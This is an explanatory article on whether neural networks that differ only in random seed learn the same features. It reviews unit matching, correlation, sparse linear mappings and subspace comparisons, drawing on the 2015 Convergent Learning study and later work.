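# How learned features vary between neural networks that differ only in random seed

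## What changes when only the random seed changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them so that the network's outputs on a set of examples get closer to the desired ones. The training program makes its random choices using a number generator, whose whole sequence is determined by one starting number, the random seed. If a researcher changes only the seed and keeps the architecture, data and settings the same, the program produces a different network. The new network usually gets about the same test score, but its weights look unrelated to the old ones when compared one by one.

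Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers study particular trained language models but aim to make claims about language models in general. The easiest way to test whether a finding generalizes is to look for it in a second network that differs only in random seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make, so the agreement between seeds gives a rough ceiling for the agreement to expect after larger changes.

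### What the seed controls

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the sources of randomness in training. The training program draws each starting weight from a probability distribution, often a bell curve around zero. It shuffles the training examples and processes them in small batches, correcting the weights after each batch. Many image-training programs also alter the examples at random, for instance by mirroring a picture (augmentation), and many programs switch off a random selection of units at each step (dropout).

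One seed can control all of these sources of randomness, or each source can have its own. Summers and Dinneen isolate a source by varying its seed and holding the others constant. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, with one seed for the starting weights and another for the order of the data. "Different seeds" can therefore mean different things in different papers. Changing the seed changes the least in fine-tuning, where researchers take a model that already has broad training (pretraining) and train it further on a narrower task, because most of the starting weights are identical in every run.

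Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. A graphics processor spreads a sum over many cores, and in some operations it adds the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. Most operations in a language model avoid this. A common exception is the backward pass of FlashAttention, which computes weight corrections and so runs only in training.

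*Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the PyTorch programming library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software versions or machines. PyTorch offers slower, deterministic versions of many operations. For cuDNN, a lower-level library, Summers and Dinneen found that users could turn off the randomness, which reduced speed by roughly 15%, but could not control it with a seed.

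The rounding differences are tiny (0.003% in one operation that Summers and Dinneen checked), but training amplifies them. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held every other source of randomness fixed and found that runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, while on a graphics processor the weights drifted apart within 100 steps. Training twice with the same seed on the same machine can therefore produce different networks.

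### Units, features and directions

A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel.

Take the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is switched on (1 rather than 0). Three hand-built networks solve it, each with one layer of two ReLU units:

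- Network A: unit 1 = max(0, x₁ − x₂), unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = unit 1 + unit 2.
- Network B: the same as A with the two units swapped.
- Network C: unit 1 = max(0, x₁ + x₂), unit 2 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: units 1 and 2 | B: units 1 and 2 | C: units 1 and 2 | Output of each network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
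| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. For example, unit 1 of network A represents "the first input is on and the second is off". A feature can also be spread over several units. Neither of A's two units alone represents "exactly one input is on". If their activations are plotted as a point in the plane, this property corresponds to distance along the direction (1, 1).

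A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, so its activations lie in a space with that many dimensions. A few directions in that space define a subspace, which contains every activation pattern that combining them can produce. Two networks may use the same subspace while their units point along different lines within it.

### Why unit 5 has no counterpart by number

Networks A and B are the same function with the units in a different order. The general formula for a network with one such layer shows why the order cannot matter:

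f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, σ is the nonlinear function, and aⱼ holds the unit's outgoing weights. The output is a sum over units, so it does not depend on their order. If unit 5 moves to position 9 along with its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. This property is called permutation symmetry, and it gives a layer of ten units 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

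Nothing in standard training favours one ordering, because the program draws the starting weights of every position from the same distribution. If a curve detector ends up as unit 5 in one run, there is no reason to look for it at unit 5 in the next. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods, note that most measures of internal similarity ignore the order of the units for this reason. The point extends to language models, where Trott observes that the position of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary too. (An attention head is a component that selects which positions in a text feed into the current one.)

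Researchers therefore compare units by their behaviour. They run both networks on the same inputs, record each unit's activations as a list, and measure how closely two lists u and v agree. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, where ū and v̄ are the averages of the lists:

r = Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² × Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two units rise and fall in exact proportion. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages:

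cos = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / √( Σᵢ uᵢ² × Σᵢ vᵢ² )

In the table, unit 1 of A has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and unit 1 of B has (0, 1, 0, 0). Both average ¼, so the deviations are (−¼, −¼, ¾, −¼) and (−¼, ¾, −¼, −¼). Their products add up to −¼, and each list's squared deviations add up to ¾. The correlation is therefore r = −¼ ÷ ¾ = −⅓, and the cosine similarity is 0. Someone who matched units by number would conclude that these two copies of the same network had nothing in common, but unit 1 of A and unit 2 of B score exactly 1 on both measures.

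Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a positive number changes neither measure. This is useful because ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Cosine similarity is also the standard way to compare two directions, but the directions have to be in the same space. The order of units is arbitrary in each separately trained network, so the coordinates of two networks don't correspond, and a raw cosine between their weights means very little.

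Reordering and rescaling are harmless because a good measure can ignore them, but other differences are harder to deal with. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on the exactly-one-input task from random starts and reached six solutions, which fall into two families. They measured how similar each network's internal responses were for every pair of inputs, and found that these patterns of similarity were nearly uncorrelated between the two families.

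They also showed that larger networks can compute the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated patterns, because one can add units whose effects cancel at the output, or duplicate existing units, without changing the function. The result shows which networks are possible, but training may never reach the unusual ones. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, all versions of a function with the smallest total squared weights share one pattern. Common training methods penalise large weights, so trained networks may vary a good deal less than is mathematically possible.

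### Four meanings of "the same"

People often conflate several questions when they ask whether two networks are "the same inside." Networks A and C give the same outputs on all four inputs, but their layers contain different information. A's layer shows which input is on if only one is, but its activations are (0, 0) both when no input is on and when both are, so nobody could tell those two cases apart from the layer alone. C's layer shows how many inputs are on, but its activations are (1, 0) whichever single input is on.

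Two networks can also contain the same information in different individual features. Suppose a network D has two units without the ReLU cut-off, which hold the sum and the difference of A's two activations. These are enough to recover A's values with simple arithmetic, but A's unit 1 correlates at only 0.58 with the sum and 0.82 with the difference, so it has no exact match in D. A researcher who looked for matching units would correctly report partial agreement, while one who compared subspaces would correctly report complete agreement.

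The steps of the computation can also differ. A detects two cases separately and adds them up, while C counts the active inputs and corrects for a count of two. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports a similar split in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some of these networks add numbers as if they were angles on a dial, and others use a qualitatively different method. The researchers varied the architecture and training settings, so the result does not show that a seed alone can switch the method.

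The difference between the two kinds of network is less clear-cut than it first looked. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number from its remainders under several divisors. Whether two networks take the same steps therefore depends on how finely one describes them.

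Gurnee and colleagues draw much the same distinctions. They call agreement in outputs functional universality, agreement in information representational universality, agreement in individual components implementation universality, and agreement in steps algorithmic universality. They add that each is usually a matter of degree. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs don't imply similar representations in earlier layers.

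Trott adds that two components might also correspond in when they appear in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Trott tested the first two on nine seeds at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment. These heads appeared at very similar times across seeds, around 1,000 training steps, but their locations in the network were less consistent.

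### What equal test scores leave open

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) distinguish in-distribution testing, which uses new examples from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution testing, which uses examples from a different source. Standard test sets in language research are in-distribution because researchers make them the same way as the training set.

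Equal scores on such a test are weak evidence that two networks are the same, even in their outputs. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of the examples, if their errors never coincide. Two networks that agree on every example of the familiar kind can still disagree on the first unfamiliar one. For the input (½, ½), which is not in the table, network A outputs 0 and network C outputs 1.

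In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets, using a million examples deliberately chosen to fit two rules equally well: "there are as many opening as closing brackets" and "the brackets nest properly". Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same sort. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((", which satisfy the first rule but break the second. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, and another rejected most of them. A small third group judged them by the first bracket alone, a shortcut those networks did not use on strings like the training examples.

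Depth and the penalty on large weights, which both varied across the 270 networks, had the most influence on which rule a network followed. Each combination of settings had 15 runs, pairing each of five seeds for the starting weights with each of three for the data order. Among networks with two or three layers, the seed also affected which rule the network followed.

The same experiment shows why finding a shared feature is not enough to establish how a network computes. Two kinds of attention head that track nesting errors were both more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues forced the heads to attend equally to all earlier positions, networks with one kind got worse at applying the rule to the unfamiliar strings, while those with the other kind got better.

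D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They contrast this with the more familiar problem of misleading data, such as photographs of moles in which doctors had inked the skin around the suspicious ones. Misleading data should produce the same defect in every run, whereas the defects caused by underspecification vary from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing, including between networks that differed only in their seed.

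None of this tells us how much ordinary networks differ internally. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether image classifiers with nearly equal scores had learned radically different features that happened to perform alike, or largely the same ones. The answer could depend on which of the four meanings of "the same" is used. If some features recur from seed to seed and others do not, we would also need to explain why chance determines only some of them.

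## The 2015 experiments that matched units between networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on the same task from different random starting weights. They call it convergent learning when networks learn largely the same features, whether single units resemble each other or groups of units span similar subspaces. In the version they presented at a workshop in December 2015, they paired units and sorted them into groups. For the 2016 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), they added a method for predicting a unit in one network from several units in the other. ICLR's *Accepted Papers (Conference Track)* lists the work among the oral presentations.

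### Four networks and their activations

The networks follow the design of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where its pattern occurs. Li and colleagues count each channel as one unit, which gives 96 units in conv1, 256 in conv2, 384 each in conv3 and conv4, and 256 in conv5.

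Li and colleagues modified AlexNet to connect every channel to the whole layer below. The original network was split across two graphics processors, so in some layers a channel received input from only half of the channels below it. With full connections, any grouping of units would come from training rather than from the wiring.

Li and colleagues trained four of these networks, Net1 to Net4, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On held-out images, the four networks ranked the correct label first 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the time (top-1 accuracy), close to the original AlexNet's 59.3%. They say the networks had different random initialisations but don't mention the order of the training images, so that may have differed too.

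Li and colleagues then ran the held-out images through each network. A conv1 channel has one activation at each of 55 × 55 positions in an image, and a channel in conv3, conv4 or conv5 has one at each of 13 × 13. A unit's list of activations therefore has an entry for every position in every image. For each pair of units in the same layer, one from each network, they computed the Pearson correlation between the two lists. The correlations for a layer form a table called the between-network correlation matrix, which has 96 rows and 96 columns for conv1 and 147,456 entries for conv4.

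The lists line up position by position, so two units score highly only if they respond to the same pattern in the same place. Two detectors for the same stripes would therefore score badly if one responded most at the centre of each dark stripe and the other at the centre of each light one.

### Two ways to pair the units

The simpler procedure, which graph theorists call semi-matching, pairs each unit in Net1 with the unit in Net2 that correlates with it most, as given by the largest entry in its row of the matrix. Two units in Net1 may end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of their correlations.

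The two procedures can give quite different answers. Suppose Net1 has units K, L and M, Net2 has units X, Y and Z, and their correlations are as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| L | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Semi-matching pairs both K and L with X, at 0.9 and 0.8, and M with Y at 0.7, for an average of 0.8. One-to-one matching selects the set of pairs with the highest total from six possible sets. If K is paired with X, the highest possible total is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7, with M paired with Y and L with Z. Pairing K with Y, L with X and M with Z gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8, so this set is selected and the average falls to 0.6. K is not paired with X, its best match, because L has no other good match.

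Someone who saw only the one-to-one result would think that M had almost no counterpart in Net2, although Y correlates with it at 0.7. Semi-matching avoids this mistake, but a search that starts from Net1 doesn't show that Z resembles nothing in Net1. Finding that requires a second search starting from Net2.

A real layer has too many possible pairings to check one at a time (about 10¹⁵⁰ for the 96 units of conv1), but efficient algorithms for the problem have existed since the 1950s. In the analysis notebook that Li and colleagues released with the paper, the computation took about 11 seconds for conv1 and nearly 12 minutes for conv4.

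One-to-one matching can also be used to reorder one network's units to agree with another's. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally fails because their units are in different orders. Li and colleagues suggested that matching the units first might make averaging work. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of ways to combine trained networks, describes matching by activations as a natural way to align them. It also describes a method that compares the weights directly and needs no data.

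### How many units had a partner

Li and colleagues report detailed matching results for one pair of networks, Net1 and Net2. In the table, the figures for units without a partner come from the paper, and the averages come from the notebook.

| Layer | Units | Average correlation, semi-matching | Average correlation, one-to-one | Units with the same partner under both | Units with no partner above 0.5 |
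|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% | 75% |

The two networks agree well at the first layer, but agreement falls through conv4, where only about 30 of the 384 units have a match above 0.5 in the other network. It rises slightly at conv5. The paper describes conv1 and conv5 as the layers that match best, but conv5 ranks fourth out of five in the notebook's averages.

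Correlations vary widely around the average within each layer. In conv1 the best pairs correlate at nearly 1 and the worst at around 0.3. Li and colleagues also found the image patch that most activates each unit. The two patches looked nearly the same in the best pairs and had little in common in the worst. The researchers concluded that some features are rare and that training doesn't always produce them, though they allowed that a feature no single unit in the other network represents might still be represented there by several units together.

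"Convergent Learning" suggests a possible reason why one-to-one matching sometimes does much worse than semi-matching. Suppose Net1 covers the subspace of human faces with six units and Net2 covers it with five. At most five of Net1's units can then be matched to a face unit in Net2. The sixth is matched to a unit for something else and gets a very low score, even though Net2 represents faces just as completely.

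This probably happens, but it can't explain much of the disagreement in the deeper layers. Semi-matching lets the sixth face unit share a partner, but this raises the conv4 average only from 0.34 to 0.37. Most conv4 units have no close counterpart even when units can share partners.

Perhaps correlation was the wrong measure, since it detects only straight-line relationships. If one unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often while another takes 1, 0 and 1 on the same inputs, their correlation is 0, although the first unit's value completely determines the second's. Mutual information picks up such cases. It measures how much knowing one value tells us about the other:

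I(U; V) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values a and b, where p(a, b) is how often they occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. If the units are unrelated, every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0. In the example the sum is 0.92 bits, which is all the information the second unit carries.

Li and colleagues estimated mutual information from 60,000 sampled activations and used it to repeat the matching. They sorted each unit's values into bands holding 5% each, with a separate band for values at or near zero. The results looked similar, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. But they showed this comparison only for conv1 and conv2, where correlation had already found partners for most units. The comparison doesn't rule out curved relationships that correlation missed in conv4, where they would matter more.

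### Predicting a unit from several others

A unit without a single good partner may still be a mixture of a few units in the other network. Stripe detectors give a simple example. Suppose Net1 has two units that respond to position x along a striped pattern as cos x and sin x, and Net2 has a unit that responds as cos(x + 45°). By a standard identity,

cos(x + 45°) = 0.71 cos x − 0.71 sin x

so Net2's unit correlates at only 0.71 with its best partner in Net1, but the two Net1 units together reproduce it exactly. (In a real network ReLU removes the negative values, which makes the relationship approximate.)

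To look for such mixtures, Li and colleagues fitted a linear mapping from Net1 to Net2 for each convolutional layer. It predicts the activation vᵢ of each Net2 unit as a weighted sum of the Net1 activations uⱼ, and the fitting procedure tries to minimise

Σᵢ (vᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ uⱼ)² + λ Σᵢⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|

averaged over images and positions. The first term is the prediction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, charges for the absolute size of every weight, at a rate λ. A weight that reduces the error by less than it costs goes to zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer units in each prediction. One-to-one matching corresponds to the extreme case where each row and each column of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

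Before fitting, Li and colleagues rescaled every unit to the same average and spread. Otherwise the mapping would have concentrated on the few most active units, where errors cost most. They reported these prediction errors:

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 |
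| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 |

In conv1 and conv2, the error hardly rises until the penalty exceeds 10⁻³, although most of the weights are zero by then. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a slightly stronger penalty of 10⁻²·⁶, which left an average of 4.7 Net1 units in each prediction and gave an error of 0.235. For conv2 they chose 10⁻³, which left an average of 2.5 units. In one conv1 example from the notebook, three units predict a fourth with weights of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.008, so the third contributes almost nothing.

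The conv2 mapping uses fewer units than the conv1 mapping (2.5 against 4.7), but it also appears to predict less, so the lower count probably isn't a sign that conv2 matches more simply. With a penalty of 10⁻¹, strong enough to suppress almost any weight, the error was between 0.477 and 0.517 in every layer, so about 0.5 seems to be the error of a mapping that predicts nothing. On that scale, the conv1 mapping accounts for roughly half of the variation in Net2's activations, and the conv2 mapping accounts for about a fifth.

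For conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why. The two networks might have learned different features in those layers, or the fitting procedure might have missed a better mapping.

Judging by the published numbers, poor fitting is probably at least part of the answer. If a unit correlates with its partner at r, a suitably scaled copy of the partner leaves a share 1 − r² of the unit's variation unexplained. The one-to-one pairs in conv5 correlate at 0.38 on average, so using them alone should leave at most about 85% unexplained, for an error of at most 0.43. The unpenalised mapping could have used those same pairs, but its error was 0.484. The same calculation gives at most 0.40 for conv3 and 0.44 for conv4, and the unpenalised mappings had higher errors there too. The mapping's poor performance is therefore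 weak evidence that the deeper layers have little in common.

### Groups of units that cover the same ground

If a few units in one network predict a few units in the other, the two groups may span roughly the same subspace. Li and colleagues looked for such groups in conv1 by clustering. They pooled the 192 units from both networks and used the weights of the sparse mapping to measure how close units were. The algorithm repeatedly merges the closest pair of units or clusters until a single cluster remains. It measures the closeness of two clusters by averaging the weights between their members.

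Most of the earliest merges joined one unit from Net1 with one from Net2, so many units had their closest match in the other network. Slightly later merges produced small mixed groups. Li and colleagues illustrated two of these groups, both with four units from each network, and interpreted each group as a four-dimensional subspace that the two networks represent with different axes.

The supplement describes a second method, spectral clustering, which works directly from the correlations, including those between units of the same network. It builds a graph that links two units if their correlation exceeds a threshold, then divides the graph where the links are weakest. In some of the resulting groups, the units share an obvious feature. One conv1 group contains detectors for edges at 135° from both networks. In conv2, four units in Net1 and three in Net2 all respond to green objects. Li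 and colleagues had used faces as a hypothetical example of such unequal numbers.

Grouping units finds shared structure that one-to-one matching misses, but it does not find a counterpart for every unit. Some clusters contained units from only one network.

Neither method directly measures how closely two subspaces coincide. The study inferred from prediction and correlation that the groups span similar subspaces, and even in conv1 the unpenalised mapping left about a third of the variation unexplained. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which examines when networks should end up alike, still cites the study for its evidence of individually similar features and of shared subspaces with different axes.

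### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues used these results to address an old question about how networks store information. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a local representation as one that uses a single computing element for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many things.

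A distributed code has the advantage that similar things can have similar patterns. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the weight changes also make the network more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's weights would not by itself affect the gorilla unit.

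In their conference talk, Li and colleagues used the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother, to introduce the question of whether a network's code is local or distributed. Their contribution was to test this with a second network. If the code is local, each unit's direction matters individually, and separately trained networks should learn the same units. If it is fully distributed, the units are one of many possible sets of axes for a large subspace. Another network would probably use different axes, and predicting one of its units would take a weighted sum of many units from the first network.

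Li and colleagues found that some units in conv1 and conv2 had a close partner in the other network, which they took as a sign of a local code. Other units had no close partner, but a few units together could predict them, which they called a slightly distributed code. They drew no such conclusion for conv3 to conv5, where the mapping had failed.

I think that much is reasonable for conv1, but the case is weaker for conv2, where the sparse mapping predicts so little. By the calculation above, the one-to-one pairs in conv2 should give an error of 0.37 or less, while the mapping with 2.5 units gives 0.392, so there is no clear sign that the extra units helped. Part of the shortfall may come from the penalty, which shrinks the useful weights as well as removing the useless ones.

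A matched unit may also represent more than one thing. Li and colleagues mention units that respond to both wheels and faces, and they leave open whether separate networks learn the same odd combinations. If the networks do, such a unit would have a close match in another network without being a local code in Hinton's sense.

### How well the conclusions hold up

Li and colleagues drew four conclusions:

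1. Networks learn some features reliably, but learn others only in some runs.
2. Units span low-dimensional subspaces that several networks share, although the individual units within a subspace differ.
3. The code is a mixture of local and slightly distributed.
4. Average activation varies a great deal between the units of one network, but the distribution of these averages is almost identical across networks.

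The paper shows results from all four networks only for the finding about average activations. In each layer, the most active units are ten to a hundred times as active as the least active ones, and the four sorted lists of averages follow similar curves. The curves match less closely at the top, where the average for the most active conv2 unit ranges from 49 to 120 across the networks.

The networks have similar curves, but their most active features differ. The two most active conv1 units in Net1 respond to plain areas of black or light blue, and nothing like them appears among the top eight in Net2 or Net3. A conv2 unit for horizontal lines has an average activation of 121.8 in Net1, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average about 27. These differences may not matter much, given the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks.

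The remaining conclusions depend mostly on Net1 and Net2. Comparing one pair can show that a feature can recur and that a unit can lack a close partner, but not how often a given feature recurs, because a feature common to both networks might be missing from Net3. Li and colleagues also did not report how much the 17% or the 92% would change with a different pair.

All four networks also share one architecture and one training set, and the matching stops at conv5. Li and colleagues collected activations from the first two fully connected layers but published no matching for them. Gurnee and colleagues later used the same method, correlating units across seeds, on GPT-2 language models, so it is not limited to image classifiers.

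The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and Li and colleagues call it modest. A correlation of 0.5 means one unit accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other. At a threshold of 0.3, nearly every conv1 unit would have a partner, while many units that have one at 0.5 would lose it at 0.9. "No partner" therefore means only that no single unit's correlation exceeds the chosen threshold, and even in conv4 the average best correlation is 0.37, well above zero. The order of the layers is more reliable than any of the percentages because the average correlations, which don't depend on a threshold, give the same order.

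A more serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Units in two networks may correlate without having learned the same features, for instance because many units respond to brightness. Choosing the best match from several hundred candidates raises the correlation further. One could measure these effects by matching untrained networks, or by randomly rotating one network's axes before matching, which keeps all the information in a layer but replaces its units with arbitrary mixtures of them. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes either comparison.

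Li and colleagues did not report scores for untrained networks, and an average correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 means little until we know what those scores would be. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, used a similar one-to-one score on small image classifiers of varying width. Pairs of untrained networks scored higher than pairs of trained ones at every width except the narrowest, which Brown and colleagues took as evidence against convergence at the level of single units. We can't simply subtract their baseline from the 2015 figures, because their networks, images and averaging across layers all differ from those of Li and colleagues.

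The best pairs in conv1 are much harder to dismiss, because they correlate at nearly 1 and respond most to nearly identical patches. A larger study, *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025), also supports part of the 2015 findings. It compared dozens of vision models and found that one-to-one scores were lower than scores that allow rotation, but still significantly above chance. For networks that differed only in seed, agreement was highest in the early layers and declined with depth.

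## Whether differently seeded networks share subspaces and coordinate axes

If a unit has no close match in another network, the other network may never have learned what that unit represents, or may represent it along different axes. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons that still work when the axes differ. Li, Yosinski and colleagues inferred that groups of units span shared subspaces, but did not measure the overlap directly.

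### The same plane with different axes

Suppose Net1 has two uncorrelated units, u₁ and u₂, that vary equally. Net2 has two units whose axes lie at 45 degrees to these:

v₁ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2
v₂ = (u₂ − u₁) / √2

| Input | Net1: u₁, u₂ | Net2: v₁, v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| b | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| c | −1, 0 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| d | 0, −1 | −0.71, −0.71 |

As with the stripe detectors described earlier, each unit correlates at only 0.71 with its best match in the other network, but a weighted sum of that network's two units reproduces it exactly. The distances between inputs also match, with a and b 1.41 apart in both networks and a and c 2 apart.

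The mismatch grows as each Net2 unit mixes more Net1 units. If each Net2 unit mixes n uncorrelated Net1 units in equal shares, no pair correlates above 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.1 for a hundred. In principle, rotation alone could produce average correlations as low as the 0.37 that Li and colleagues found in conv4.

Rotation hides a good deal of agreement between seeds in at least one real case. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares three seeds of ResNet-18, an image classifier, using the features that feed its final layer. Features with the same index in two seeds have an average correlation of 0.003. The study then applies orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings one network's activations closest to the other's. When the alignment is fitted on half of the test images, the average correlation on the other half is 0.813. Some of that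 rise comes from reordering the units, which the alignment can also do, so the figures don't isolate the effect of tilted axes.

Methods for comparing two networks' representations differ in which changes they ignore. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes several. One-to-one matching ignores only the order of the units, Procrustes alignment also ignores rotation, and linear prediction also ignores stretching and squashing. Two networks can match perfectly under linear prediction even if different inputs lie close together in each.

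### Subspace match in convolutional layers

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of a shared subspace into an exact test. They write each unit's activations on a set of inputs as a vector z. A set of units X in one network and a set Y in the other form a match if each unit in either set is nearly a weighted sum of the units in the other set:

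dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ ε |z_x| for every x in X
dist(z_y, span(z_X)) ≤ ε |z_y| for every y in Y

Here span(z_Y) is the subspace spanned by the vectors of Y, dist is the distance from z_x to the nearest point in that subspace, and |z_x| is the length of z_x. With ε = 0, the two sets must span the same subspace. With ε = 0.5, the distance can be up to half the length of the unit's vector.

The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a single largest one, the maximum match. An algorithm finds it by starting with all the units and repeatedly deleting any that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce to within ε, until no more need to be deleted. The similarity score is the fraction of units that remain.

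A simple match is one that can't be built by combining smaller matches. Wang and colleagues proved that every match is a union of simple matches, so the sizes of the simple matches show how fine-grained the agreement is. Two copies of a network with the units in a different order would have many simple matches, each containing one unit from each copy. In the 45-degree example, for any ε below 0.71, the only match contains all four units, so the similarity score is 1 even though no single unit in one network matches a single unit in the other.

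Wang and colleagues used VGG and ResNet image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different starting weights and averaged the score over all pairs of networks. The score varied little between pairs. It was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks.

Layers near the input and output sometimes scored much higher. Wang and colleagues give fairly mundane reasons for this. Filters in early layers have few weights, so they can vary less. Layers near the output have to resemble each other because accurate networks give similar answers, and a less accurate VGG network on ImageNet showed no such rise near the output. Even the high-scoring layers had very few small simple matches.

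That last finding is hard to reconcile with the best-matched conv1 pairs from 2015, which had correlations of nearly 1, though the networks and criteria differed. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different things or subspace match was the wrong measure.

The measure can give a score of 0 to layers that share a direction. Suppose Net1 has units a and b, and Net2 has units (a + b)/√2 and c, where a, b and c are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The planes spanned by each network's units share a direction, and Net1 predicts one of Net2's units perfectly. But if ε is below about 0.71, Net2 can't reproduce either a or b to within ε, so the algorithm deletes both. That leaves nothing in Net1 to match Net2's units, and the score is 0. A score near zero therefore rules out large groups of units that predict each other well in both directions, but the layers may still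 share a lot of information.

### Differences in how networks arrange images

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared distances between images instead of matching units. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, All-CNN-C, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The copies differed only in their starting weights, and all processed the training images in the same order. Each copy classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test images correctly.

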